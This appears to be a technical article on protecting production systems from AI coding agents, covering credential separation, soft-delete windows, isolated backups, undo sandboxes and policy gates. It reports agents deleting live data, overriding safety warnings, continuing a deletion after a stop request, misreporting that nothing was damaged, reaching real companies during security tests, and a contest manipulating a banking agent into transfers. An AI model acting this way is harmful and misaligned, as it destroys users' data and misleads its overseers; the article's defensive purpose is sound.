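| Storage | Deleting the test copy's files deletes the live files too |
| Resource identifiers | A request meant for staging names a production resource, and the service carries it out |

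These layers only partly make up for one another. If an agent mistakenly sends a deletion request with a production identifier, a credential that works only in staging will block it. That credential gives no protection when a folder in the test copy links to a live folder on the same disk, because the deletion never passes through the cloud service that checks the credential.

The credentials layer often fails because of a settings file. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Will Madden (2026) of Prisma, which makes software for managing databases, describes an agent that was asked to change one field and dropped 87 tables because the `.env` file held the address of the production database. Database tools commonly warn before such a step, but Madden notes that the warning often includes the option that overrides it, and an agent trying to finish its task may well add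 that option.

Madden gives another example from older versions of his company's product. These versions needed a scratch database to plan a change, and they erased it at the start of every run. A user who pasted the production address into the scratch database field would lose the live data without any prompt. Madden suggests that this happened to a developer whose tables turned up empty in July 2026, but he doesn't show that the scratch database was the cause.

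### The Terraform case

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses on data and machine learning. On 26 February 2026 he lost its entire course platform while he was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud. He describes what happened in his newsletter, alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

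Grigorev uses Terraform, a program that builds cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform records everything it has created in a state file, which it uses to determine what to change. The command `terraform destroy` deletes everything listed in that file.

Grigorev added the new website to the course platform's Terraform setup so the two could share a private network, which he thought would save $5–10 a month. Claude Code advised him to keep them separate. He was working on a new laptop, and the state file, Terraform's list of the resources it manages, was still on the old one. Without that list, Terraform started to build the whole platform a second time. Grigorev stopped it and told Claude Code to delete only the duplicates.

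While the agent was doing this, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop. The agent unpacked it into the working folder, replacing the list of duplicates with the list of real infrastructure. It then proposed running `terraform destroy`, saying it would be simpler than removing the duplicates one at a time. Grigorev hadn't noticed the change and let it run the command, which deleted the platform's servers, its network, and a database with two and a half years of students' work. Amazon restored the database a day later from a copy that Grigorev couldn't see.

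Fortune traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake created the duplicates, but it couldn't have deleted the platform by itself, because at that point the state file listed only the duplicates. The deletion also required the real state file and a credential with access to the real platform.

Grigorev has since given the new website its own Terraform project and moved the state file to shared storage. A mix-up is now less likely, but both websites are still in one Amazon account. If the production state file ended up in the agent's folder again, a credential for that account would still let `terraform destroy` delete the platform. If the new website had been in a separate account and the agent's credential had worked only there, the agent could not have deleted the resources listed in the production state file. Grigorev says he would use separate accounts if he had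 a team, but considers them too much work for one person. He now runs the Terraform commands himself.

### Test copies that were not copies

A test environment can have its own name and folder and still share its contents with the live system. In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds. According to Infobae, he had asked for eleven repairs to tools that analyse historical stock options data, and the first ten went well. For the last one, the agent had to rebuild "mirror", a test environment meant for trying changes without touching the originals.

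Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains how an agent's script for deleting the old mirror also deleted files from the live project. The mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look normal but lead to a folder somewhere else on the computer. These junctions led to the live project. The agent had given the script a safeguard against following symbolic links, but Windows treats junctions as a different type of link. The script therefore followed all of them and deleted 55,550 files in total, including most of the local git history. A list of 7,221 file names survived, but not the contents needed to restore the files.

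The story depends on one person's account, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* notes that the Reddit post has since disappeared. The mechanism is still believable. Leong's older permission check had a similar gap, since it read a path without following its links.

Other clean-ups that involved no links also went wrong in 2026. OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. According to Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), the model had tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder, at a temporary folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. This happened mostly when users had given the agent full access and turned off the sandbox. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an agent testing whether a new script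 would refuse to delete the home folder. The script refused, but the test's clean-up step reused the variable that held the folder's location and deleted the folder.

In each of these cases, only a name or a variable marked the files as disposable. The agent's account owned both those files and the live ones, so the operating system would have let it delete either. Running the agent in a virtual machine with a true copy and no live folders would have limited all three losses to the copy, as would running it under a separate user account without permission to write to the live folders.

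AI companies have had the same problem with networks. They test their models' hacking skills in environments that are supposed to have no connection to real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that Claude models reached the internet during such tests and gained access to three real organisations' systems. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes this to misconfigured test environments. Anthropic looked for these incidents after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment. That failure was different because OpenAI's models got past a barrier that did exist.

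*Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs. Three incidents in that many runs is about one in 47,000, but this isn't the chance that an agent will use an open path, because nobody has published how many of the runs had one. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the models mistakenly assumed everything around them was simulated. This matters for ordinary companies because an agent has less reason to be careful in what its instructions call a test system, so it may send riskier commands through a hidden path from staging to production than anyone would send to production directly. The agent at PocketOS also wrote that it had guessed its deletion would stay in staging.

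### Realistic data without the live system

Hastily invented test data lacks the duplicates, blanks and odd spellings of a real database, so code that works on it may fail in production. This gives developers a reason to connect the agent to production. A masked copy of the live database removes most of that reason. To make one, a program copies the database and replaces personal details with invented ones, using the same substitute for a customer in every table so that the records still match. It leaves blank fields blank and replaces very long names with equally long ones, because such values can make software fail.

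Email addresses need particular care because a test system with real addresses can email real customers. Notes and comments are the hardest part to mask because they may contain anything, so it is safest to leave them out. The masking has to finish before the agent gets access, since an agent that did the masking itself would have to read the original data.

A full copy of a large database takes time and storage. Some providers offer copy-on-write branches, which need much less of both. A new branch points to the same stored blocks as the original. When somebody changes a block through the branch, the database writes a new version that only the branch uses. If an agent changes 1 GB in a branch of a 200 GB database, the branch takes up about 1 GB. If the agent deletes everything in the branch, the original still has its blocks. The junctions in the mirror also saved space by sharing files,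 but deleting a file through a junction deleted the original.

A branch of the production database contains real customers' details, so a company can make one masked copy every night and create the agent's branches from that. Branches often belong to the same project as the live database, and a token that can delete a branch may be able to delete the live database too. A build system, rather than the agent, should therefore create and delete the branches.

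### One change from branch to release

Suppose the sailing-club company stores the status of each booking as free text and wants to allow only "confirmed", "waiting" and "cancelled". In a thread on Replit's forum, *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a user planning a similar change could not find a way to convert the live data when publishing.

A migration is a file of commands that changes a database's structure or converts its data. Makerkit's *Database Migrations*, a guide for web developers, gives four steps for converting the data in a column: add a new column, copy the values into it, drop the old column and rename the new one. Running all four steps at once deletes the original values before anyone finds an error in the conversion, so Makerkit splits the change into two releases.

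1. The build system creates a branch of last night's masked copy and gives the agent a login that works only there.
2. The agent writes a migration that adds a column and converts the old values. Of the 40,000 bookings on the branch, 312 contain "canceled" with one l, and nine contain remarks such as "paid, ask Tom". The agent adds a rule for the spelling and lists the nine for a person to decide. It also changes the app to write both columns.
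3. The agent proposes the migration and the new code as a change to the repository. It has no permission to accept the change itself.
4. The build system runs the same file on a fresh branch of production, which the agent can't read. It reports the number of bookings before and after, any empty values, and how long the conversion took.
5. A colleague reviews the file, the code and the report.
6. The release system, using a credential that the agent has never had, confirms that the file is the one the colleague reviewed. It adds the column, starts the new version of the app, and only then converts the existing bookings. In the opposite order, bookings that arrived in between would have no new status.
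7. Two weeks later, a second migration goes through the same steps and removes the old column.

The agent does most of the work in this arrangement, but its own login cannot access the live database. This protection fails if the agent can control the release system, for example by editing the release script or approving its own change. Madden describes a service that Prisma was planning in July 2026, which would test a migration on a copy of production and then run it remotely, so that neither the developer nor the agent needs the database password. The agent would still hold a token for requesting migrations. If that token allowed it to request releases as well as trial runs, the service would run a destructive migration like any other.

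The release system should also check that it is working on the right database. Prisma 8 records each database's version and refuses a migration that starts from a different version. Madden writes that this stops a migration sent to the wrong address, but it works only when the two databases are at different versions. Staging and production are often at the same version just before a release.

### What separation costs

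Staging environments gradually stop matching production. If an engineer changes a setting in production during an outage and forgets to change it in staging, tests in staging become a slightly less reliable guide to how production will behave. Building both environments from the same written description helps, as does replacing the test data every night. Some faults will still appear only in production, because they depend on thousands of simultaneous users, a real payment provider or an unusual record that masking removed from the test data.

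Separation is also inconvenient, and people look for ways around it. In another thread on Replit's forum, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a user calls the separate databases "a little annoying" and asks for the old arrangement back. One reply suggests pointing the published app at the development database, which would recreate the set-up in which Lemkin lost his data. Another recommends having the agent write a script that pushes development data into production. The need is real, since somebody who has entered a product catalogue in development doesn't want to type it in again. If a provider offers a reviewed way to copy selected tables, its users have less reason to work around the separation.

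Separating environments often costs little. Grigorev shared a network to save at most $120 a year, and after the deletion he had to move to a support plan that adds about 10% to his Amazon bill. The extra logins and duplicated settings are a greater burden for one person than for a company with an infrastructure team. One account may be enough for a live system that somebody could rebuild from its code in an hour, but customer records justify separate accounts even in a very small firm.

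### Read-only access and temporary elevation

An agent that repairs outages cannot do all its work on a copy, because the fault is in the live system. The usual compromise is to let the agent read production at all times but change it only for a short period after somebody approves. SaaStr similarly asks for explicit, temporary authorisation and a record of everything the agent does.

Read access is enough for much of the diagnosis. The agent can compare logs, look up recent releases and query a replica, where a slow query won't hold up the live database. The replica runs slightly behind, so the newest records may be missing. But live tables contain personal details and sometimes passwords or tokens, and an agent that finds a token may be able to do more than read. In Postgres, a query that appears only to read can also call a stored function that changes data with its owner's rights. A replica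 rejects such a change however the query is written, so it is a firmer limit than a rule that inspects the text of queries.

Temporary elevation gives the agent a second credential for one operation on one resource, perhaps for 15 minutes. Twenty repairs a month would then total five hours of write access instead of about 720. The risk falls by less than the 99% reduction in hours, because the agent makes its changes during those five hours, often in an outage with an impatient engineer waiting. As with any short-lived token, the narrow permissions provide more protection than the expiry time.

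The agent should make the approved change in a new session, with the elevated credential and a description of the repair, because a long diagnostic session may contain wrong assumptions about which server is which and old log messages that read like instructions. A company can also avoid granting elevated access in many cases by giving the agent a few fixed repairs that are easy to reverse, such as restarting a server or returning to the previous release. Deleting and recreating an environment should not be one of these repairs, even though an agent may propose it as the simplest fix, as Kiro reportedly did at Amazon.

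## Delaying deletion and keeping backups apart

Some agents have to delete things in production, such as expired bookings, old log files or unused servers. A token limited to that work still permits a wrong deletion within its scope, but the service that receives the request can wait before it destroys anything. With soft delete, the service marks the data as deleted and hides it at once, but keeps it for a set period, called the window, during which somebody can restore it. When the window ends, the service purges the data, which removes it permanently.

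### Who may mark, restore and purge

Data starts out active. A deletion request changes its state to marked deleted, and users and programs stop seeing it. It stays restorable until a deadline, which is the time of the request plus the length of the window. After the deadline, the service purges it. Each change needs its own permission:

| Change | Who may trigger it |
|---|---|
| Active to marked deleted | The agent, if its token covers the item, or a person |
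| Marked deleted back to active | A person responsible for the data |
| Marked deleted to purged, after the deadline | A scheduled job with its own credential |
| Marked deleted to purged, before the deadline | A named person, with a second person's approval |
| A longer or shorter window | An administrator, and only for later deletions |

The agent appears only in the first row. It may mark data as deleted, but it may never purge it, shorten the window or alter the backups. An agent that wrongly decides that a database is unneeded has no reason to stop after marking it as deleted, so it must be unable to perform the later steps.

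In Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's store for passwords and encryption keys, nobody can reuse the name of a deleted vault until its retention period ends or someone purges the vault. An agent that deletes a vault in order to recreate it may therefore have a reason to purge it too. Microsoft makes purging a separate permission, so a customer can let an agent delete a vault without letting it purge the vault.

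A service can implement the queue in a few lines:

```
delete(item, caller):
    refuse unless caller may mark item
    if item.state is active:
        item.state = marked
        item.purge_after = now + window
        notify the owner

restore(item, caller):
    refuse unless caller may restore item
    if item.state is marked and now < item.purge_after:
        item.state = active

purge_job():                  # runs with its own credential
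    for each item where state is marked and now >= purge_after:
        destroy item
```

Deletion requests apply only to active items, so a second request for the same item does nothing. Without this check, an agent that repeats a request after an unclear reply might permanently delete an item that its first request had only marked for deletion. Deletion, restore and purge must also each lock the item while they run, or a last-second restore could conflict with the purge.

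The deadline for permanent deletion is stored with each item, so shortening the window doesn't affect data already in the queue. Google Cloud says its file storage also works this way. But an agent could still set the window to zero and then delete data. According to Google Cloud's instructions, changing the window requires the `storage.buckets.update` permission, so the agent's token should not include it.

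Companies often build the same queue for single rows in their own databases, with a `deleted_at` column that holds the time of deletion. The agent's login then needs no permission to delete rows. But if the agent can write any date into that column, it can enter one from last year, and the purge job will remove the row the same night. A stored function that always enters the current time prevents this.

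### Railway's change after PocketOS

Railway's dashboard already had a 48-hour queue like this, but the API request that deleted PocketOS's database bypassed it. Railway announced the same 48-hour delay for the API in its 1 May changelog, *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026). Abdelwahab writes that Railway now delays the deletion of a volume's backups too.

He doesn't give the length of this second delay. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, which helps a customer who finds bad data in a volume that still exists. But if the backups disappear 48 hours after the volume does, an 89-day backup gives the customer no more time than the volume itself. Railway also restores backups only into the same project and environment, so customers can't use them to rebuild the database elsewhere.

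Railway's restore procedure is well designed because a customer who picks the wrong backup in a panic can return to the old volume. Railway attaches the backup as a new volume and leaves the old one in the project, disconnected. Nothing changes for users until the customer deploys.

### Choosing the window

The soft-deletion window has to be longer than the time it takes to notice the loss and act on it. Suppose an agent deletes a table at 18:00 on Friday and the first person to need it arrives at 09:00 on Monday. That is 63 hours later, and a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday evening. Over a four-day Easter weekend, from Thursday evening to Tuesday morning, the gap is 111 hours. A seven-day window (168 hours) would still leave 57 hours to act.

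*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence on how quickly users notice harm. It covers 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, the same collection that Rashidi mentions. Among the cases where the time of discovery is known, the user noticed immediately in 83%, only later in 10% and not at all in 8%. The last group mostly involves secretly copied passwords, which delaying deletion would not undo. The paper doesn't give the delay for the 10%, and people are more likely to report a loss they noticed, so the true share of late discoveries may be higher.

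The queue can easily shorten the time before somebody notices a deletion by messaging the owner whenever an agent marks production data. If that happens on a Friday, somebody may see the message that evening. The queue shouldn't send a message for every temporary file, or the owner will stop reading them.

Recovery can take longer than people expect, because a restore often brings back less than the deletion removed. A storage bucket (a top-level container for files) restored with Google's command-line tool comes back empty, and the files need a second operation. A restored Key Vault lacks its earlier access roles, so somebody has to set them up again. A customer who waited 30 hours for an answer, as Crane did with Railway, would have to notice the loss within 18 hours to stay inside a 48-hour window. Since restoring ends the countdown to permanent deletion, a team in doubt should restore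 first and investigate afterwards.

Longer windows cost storage. Once the queue has been running for a full window, it holds the amount deleted per day multiplied by the window's length in days. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* confirms that Google charges for this data at the same rate as for live data. At an illustrative price of $0.02 per GB per month, the bill would be:

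| Deleted per day | 7-day window | 30-day window | 90-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 GB of old documents | 140 GB, $2.80 a month | 600 GB, $12 | 1,800 GB, $36 |
| 5,000 GB of temporary files | 35,000 GB, $700 a month | 150,000 GB, $3,000 | 450,000 GB, $9,000 |

Delaying the deletion of production databases is cheap because companies rarely delete them. If the sailing-club company's database took up 200 GB, keeping it for 30 days after an agent deleted it by mistake would cost $4.

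Temporary files are expensive to protect, so Google advises customers to keep them in a separate bucket with soft delete turned off. A person should decide what goes into that bucket, since an agent may mistake valuable files for temporary ones.

The extra charge for soft delete also leads companies to turn it off. Instaclustr, which hosts databases for other companies, disabled it on its customers' Google buckets. It cited the charge as one reason and said its own backups already allow deleted data to be restored for seven days. That may be a reasonable choice, but a customer who had read only Google's documentation would have wrongly assumed that soft delete was still on.

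### Defaults and limits at several providers

The services differ in how long they wait and in what ends the protection early:

| Service | After a deletion, by default | What the customer can set | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway volumes | Restorable for 48 hours | Backups kept for 6, 27 or 89 days | Wiping a volume deletes its backups |
| Google Cloud Storage (files) | Restorable for 7 days | 7 to 90 days, or 0 for no window | No restore after deletion of the whole project |
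| Azure Key Vault (passwords and keys) | Restorable for 90 days | 7 to 90 days, only on creating the vault | Early purge possible unless the customer turns on purge protection |
| Amazon RDS (databases) | No restorable state | Final snapshot, retained backups, deletion protection | The deletion request itself can decline the first two |
| AWS KMS (encryption keys) | Key unusable, deletion reversible for 30 days | 7 to 30 days | All data encrypted with the key is lost afterwards |

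Amazon's database service needs the most care because it has no deletion queue and relies on settings instead. One setting, deletion protection, blocks deletion requests until somebody turns it off. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, it is on by default for databases created in the console, Amazon's web dashboard. Agents and scripts usually create databases through the API, so somebody has to turn protection on for those. An agent whose deletion request is blocked may well turn protection off itself, since that takes only one command.

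Whoever sends the request to delete a database also chooses whether Amazon takes a final snapshot (a complete copy of the database at that moment) and whether it keeps the automated backups. An agent with permission to delete the database can therefore skip the snapshot and delete the automated backups in the same request.

Deleting a database on AWS can either permanently delete its automated backups or keep them for their normal period, depending on an option in the request, so a script should always set that option explicitly. AWS's own documentation is inconsistent on this point. According to *DeleteDBInstance*, a reference page for programmers, all the automated backups are permanently deleted, but according to an AWS help article, they are kept for their normal period. Even retained backups eventually run out, because they expire and no new ones replace them, and AWS's *Retaining automated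 backups* strongly suggests taking a final snapshot in any case.

If the agent's work includes deleting databases, a small program between it and Amazon can send the request with the safe options already fixed, like the go-between for broad tokens described earlier. The agent's own credential should not permit it to delete databases or snapshots, change a database's settings, or run `delete-db-instance-automated-backup`. According to AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups*, that single command removes a backup kept after its database was deleted. In the console, Amazon requires the user to type "delete me" before it deletes a database or a retained backup. The command-line versions take options instead, so this safeguard, like Railway's old delay, mainly protects people using the web interface.

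Amazon also tells customers who accidentally delete a database to contact support immediately, because recovery might be possible for up to six days. As with Railway's disaster backups, customers can't rely on this recovery.

### What a deletion queue misses

Most of the harm that agents do to files would never enter a queue of deletions. Zhong and colleagues examined the 207 reports that described either confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. In 44% of them the agent had overwritten or altered data, in 39% it had deleted something, and in 17% it had leaked a secret. A company needs other controls for the losses that a queue doesn't catch:

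| Loss | Why the queue misses it | Control that helps |
|---|---|---|
| An overwritten file | The file still exists, with new contents | Versioning |
| Changed or blanked database rows | The rows still exist | Point-in-time recovery |
| A destroyed encryption key | The data survives but nobody can read it | A waiting period for keys |
| Backups deleted along with their database | The queue holds only the database | Backups under a separate account |
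| Deletion of the whole project | The queue is inside the project | Deletion protection on the project |
| An older API operation | Its code doesn't use the queue | One deletion routine behind every interface |
| Direct access to the disk | The queue's code never runs | Write-once copies elsewhere |
| Sent messages, payments, disclosed data | There is nothing to restore | A delay before sending, or approval |

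Versioning keeps a file's old contents whenever a program replaces the file. Google's soft delete offers some of the same protection because it also keeps overwritten files.

Point-in-time recovery does a similar job for a database. The service takes regular snapshots and keeps a log of every change. To return to 14:02, it loads the last snapshot before that time and replays the log up to 14:02. Suppose an agent sets all 40,000 of the sailing company's bookings to "cancelled" at 14:03, and someone notices at 16:00. Restoring the whole database would undo the mistake but also erase two hours of new bookings. So the engineers restore the 14:02 state as a second database and copy only the status column back. They still have to work out what to do with bookings that customers cancelled themselves in those two hours.

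The loss of an encryption key is easy to overlook because the data still looks intact. AWS makes a key unusable as soon as somebody schedules its deletion, but destroys it only after a waiting period. This works well for a key in daily use, because every program that depends on it fails at once and somebody cancels the deletion. If a key protects only old backups, the loss may go unnoticed for months, until somebody tries to open one. AWS describes the deletion as irreversible once the waiting period ends, so the agent's token should not include permission to schedule key deletion.

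The PocketOS loss involved both the older API operation and the deleted backups listed in the table. A provider can fix the API problem by having every interface call the same deletion routine, so that new interfaces include the delay automatically. Customers can't make that change, but they can test deletion through each interface on a throwaway project and lock the real project where the provider allows it. Google calls this lock a lien and recommends it because soft delete can't restore anything once the project is gone.

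Some actions can't be undone. Zhong and colleagues point out that nobody can "unread" a leaked credential, though replacing it quickly makes the leaked copy worthless, which isn't possible with customers' medical details. A company can hold each email in an outbox for ten minutes so that somebody can cancel it. It can also hold a payment and cancel it before the bank receives it, but after that it depends on the recipient to return the money.

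### Backups out of the agent's reach

In two cases from autumn 2026, similar mistakes had very different results. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He came back to a message that Claude had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the files were later recovered through Dropbox.

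The Russian technology site CNews describes a worse outcome in *ИИ Claude уничтожил 116 ГБ проектов программиста, который попросил почистить временные файлы* (2026). A Windows user had Claude Code analyse a machine-learning competition. One of its helper agents decided to clear up temporary files, but a faulty command deleted the user's personal files instead. The deletion ran for about 50 minutes and continued even after the user tried to stop it and received a message that the task had stopped. Claude Code then checked that folders such as Documents and Downloads still existed and concluded that nothing was damaged, although the folders were empty. Most of the 116 GB was lost. The account comes from one user's report on GitHub.

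This user was at the computer, so he noticed sooner than many people would and tried to intervene while files were still disappearing. But he had no second copy of most of them, apart from some projects he had also stored on GitHub. The Windows recycle bin, which is a soft-delete queue, was empty. Deletion commands usually bypass it, and any program running under the user's account can empty it.

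Baude's files survived because another company's servers still had them. Dropbox copies changes from the computer, including deletions, so an up-to-date mirror alone would have lost the files too. Recovery depends on the service keeping deleted files for a while. Claude had asked Baude whether he could restore the files or it should try again through the browser. Letting it use the browser would have given the same agent access to the surviving copy.

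A company can deliberately create this separation by opening a second cloud account for backups, with its own administrator. A program in that account reads the production database every night and stores a copy. No credential in the production account gives access to the backup account, so even an agent with the broadest production token can't reach the copies. If production sent the copies instead, it would need a credential that can write to the backup account, and that credential might also be able to overwrite the previous night's copy.

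Write-once storage prevents anyone, including the backup account's own users, from changing or deleting a backup until a date fixed in advance. Google offers this as Bucket Lock and Object Retention Lock, and its soft delete can give the company more time to recover a file deleted after the lock expires. The company also can't remove a file stored by mistake, and must pay to store it until the lock expires.

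Separate copies still have to go back far enough. If an agent damages a table and nobody notices for ten days, seven nightly copies will all contain the damage. Separate copies also need an encryption key that the production account can't delete. After the PocketOS incident, one customer in sungkhum's thread added a second backup to their project, alongside Railway's own. That helps if the volume is deleted, but a token for the whole project may give access to both backups.

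### Laws that require erasure

A company sometimes has to destroy data that these controls are designed to keep. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have a company erase their personal data without undue delay. The company normally has to respond within a month. Soft deletion alone doesn't satisfy such a request, because the record is still in the database.

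Suppose a member of a sailing club asks for erasure on 1 March. The company checks the request, marks the record for deletion on 6 March, and purges it on 20 March, after a 14-day window. But every backup made before the purge still contains the record. If the company keeps monthly backups for 89 days, as Railway does, the last copy may survive until the middle of June. A write-once backup locked for seven years would keep the record for that long.

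One remedy is for the company to keep a list of erased records' identifiers outside the backups and delete those records again after every restore. This keeps them out of the live system, though they remain in storage until the backups expire. Whether that is acceptable depends on the applicable law and the regulator.

A more thorough method encrypts each customer's data with a separate key. When a customer asks for erasure, the company destroys that key, which makes every copy of the data unreadable, including the locked ones. But destroying all the keys would quickly erase every customer's data, so key deletion needs a waiting period too. Amazon's 7-day minimum fits easily within a month, and its 30-day default can also fit if the company acts on the first day. An agent that handles erasure requests can find and mark the records, but a person should approve an early purge or the destruction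 of a key.

### Undo systems built for agents

Soft delete leaves users without their data until somebody restores it. Several research systems intervene earlier by keeping an agent's changes separate from the live files until someone accepts them.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the computer's real files. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately, and when the agent deletes one, YoloFS only hides it from the agent. The agent works as if its changes were real, while the original files stay as they were. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of changed files, and the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits them (applies them to the real files) or discards them. The agent has no permission to commit. Because reading a secret can't be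 undone, YoloFS also asks the user before letting the agent open files in certain places.

The researchers tested this with 11 ordinary-looking commands that also did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in ten cases and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight cases. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job. One was an installation script that replaced the project's settings with production defaults, which Claude judged safe and expected.

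In those three cases the damage was still waiting for the user's decision, so Zhong and colleagues count the real files as protected in all 11. But they didn't test whether a user would notice the damage. Their collection includes 80 reports in which users had let the agent act without approvals, and someone who commits every change without reading it will still lose the files. The test projects were also tiny, at 10 to 41 lines of code, which made the unexpected changes easy to see.

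On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS (99%) as without it (98%). With YoloFS, it needed the user 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9, and reading and writing files was almost as fast as usual. YoloFS therefore protects local work with little drawback, but it covers only files, so a request to delete a cloud database would still be sent.

Other systems undo changes automatically. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a program that copies the agent's working folder before any command that might change it. The program restores the copy if the command ends with an error and discards it if the command succeeds. It restored the folder in all 20 tests with failing commands.

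That rule works for a half-finished installation, but a mistaken deletion usually completes without an error, and the program then discards the only copy. Yan relies on a list of forbidden commands to prevent such deletions, but these lists are easy to get around. Yan also gives the slowdown as 14.5%, but the measured time rose from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds, an increase of about 39%.

Most of that time goes into copying the whole folder, even though little of a sandbox changes between steps. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *DeltaBox* that a step altered, on average, about 0.005% of the files and 12% of the memory of the running programs. Their sandbox stores only the differences. It also restores the files and the running programs together, because a program whose memory refers to a file that no longer exists can fail in new ways. Saving a restore point takes 10.83 milliseconds and happens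 while the model is generating its next request. Going back takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, compared with 425 and 644 milliseconds in two existing sandboxes.

Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox to let agents try many solutions quickly and to speed up training. They didn't test it as protection for live systems, but its speed still matters for safety because it removes the main excuse for not keeping a restore point before every command. The hard part is noticing a problem before the sandbox discards the restore point.

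Delayed deletion and backups can't undo a sent email or a request to another company's service. Yan suggests equipping the sandbox to reverse each operation, for example by shutting down a rented server if a later step fails. This works for things the agent has created, but restoring a deleted database still requires a copy.

*Cordon* (2026) instead holds back outside effects. It groups the agent's local changes and pending outside actions into one unit, which it either carries out or cancels as a whole. An email can wait until the end of a task, but an agent that orders a new server needs the server's address before it can continue. Requests like this have to go out while the task is still running, so any check on them has to happen before they are sent.

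## Checking risky actions before they run

A policy gate is code outside the model that checks each tool call before it runs. It allows the call, refuses it, or holds it until a person decides. Claude Code and Cursor can run a company's own program before a command and wait for its decision. A gate can also be a separate program between the agent and a service, like the one Millstone and colleagues tested.

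A token's permissions are the same for every request, but a gate's decision can also depend on the circumstances. Millstone and colleagues give the example of releasing new software, which might be part of an agent's job but still require a person's approval after office hours.

### One deletion request at the gate

Suppose the sailing-club company lets an agent clear out unused storage in staging. The agent finds a volume that it takes for an old test copy and requests its deletion. The company's gate is a separate program that holds the hosting token, so the agent has no other way to send requests to the hosting provider. The request goes through these steps:

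1. The gate learns which agent is calling from the platform that started the agent. It ignores any name in the request, because an agent could otherwise claim the identity of one with looser rules.
2. It translates the call into an operation and a resource, here "delete" and "volume `vol-7f3a`". It refuses any call that it can't translate.
3. It looks up the volume in the provider's records. The volume turns out to hold the live booking database, and the last write was 40 seconds ago.
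4. It applies the company's rules. An agent may delete a staging volume that no service uses. A person has to approve the deletion of a production volume, and no agent may delete a backup. The gate refuses anything the rules don't cover.
5. Because this volume is in production, the gate stores the exact request, sends nothing to the provider and asks the engineer on duty.
6. The engineer refuses, and the gate reports this to the agent. If nobody had answered within an hour, the gate would have refused the request itself.

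*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an audit of three agent frameworks. All three limit which tools an agent can use, but none checks the arguments of each call by default. Without that check, a framework that lets an agent delete a staging volume will also let it delete a production volume.

A gate inside the harness may also have too little information. For example, the command `python cleanup.py` doesn't show what the script will delete. A gate on the route to the provider receives the deletion request itself, whichever program sends it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) likewise notes that controls on network requests and running programs cover routes that checks on tool calls may miss. However, somebody has to write the translation for every operation the agent needs.

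### Permitted and forbidden actions

Most of the published lists of forbidden commands covered by Rashidi's review were incomplete. There are many ways to write the same deletion, so an agent that can't use `rm` to delete a folder can use `find` with its delete option, a line of Python or a request to a cloud provider.

A list of permitted actions avoids this problem, but its entries can be too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. It adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts with a program such as Python, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or of those with a rule. A rule that permits Python permits anything a Python script can do, so in practice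 it permits nearly every command.

A good list of operations is easier to write than a good list of command text. A provider's API has a limited number of ways to delete a volume, and the gate can treat them all as one operation. Whoever writes the list still has to find them all, including older API operations like the one that deleted PocketOS's database.

### The Open Agent Passport

The Open Agent Passport is an open specification for policy gates. Its author, Uchi Uchibeke, founded APort Technologies, which develops the main implementation. A passport is a signed file that lists what an agent may do and within what limits, such as payments of up to $5,000 each. The gate blocks a call if the passport is inactive or doesn't list the operation, if no policy exists for that operation, or if the call breaks one of the policy's rules. The decision doesn't involve a language model, so the same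 request, passport and policy always give the same result. The median decision took 53 milliseconds, excluding network time.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making transfers. Under a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. Under the strictest policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed.

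These two figures are a poor measure of how well the gate works. The permissive policy allowed payments to anyone, so the gate had little to refuse. The strictest policy allowed no payments, which a gate can enforce by refusing every request. Participants also chose which level to attack.

Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, acknowledges that the zero at the strictest level follows from the policy and provides a fairer test. He replayed 4,371 attacks from the contest on 14 models, with and without the gate. Three of the policies restricted payments to one to three named recipients. Under those policies, the models paid someone else in 140 of 76,842 runs without the gate and in none of 69,297 runs with it. Of the runs with the gate, 25,370 still included a permitted payment.

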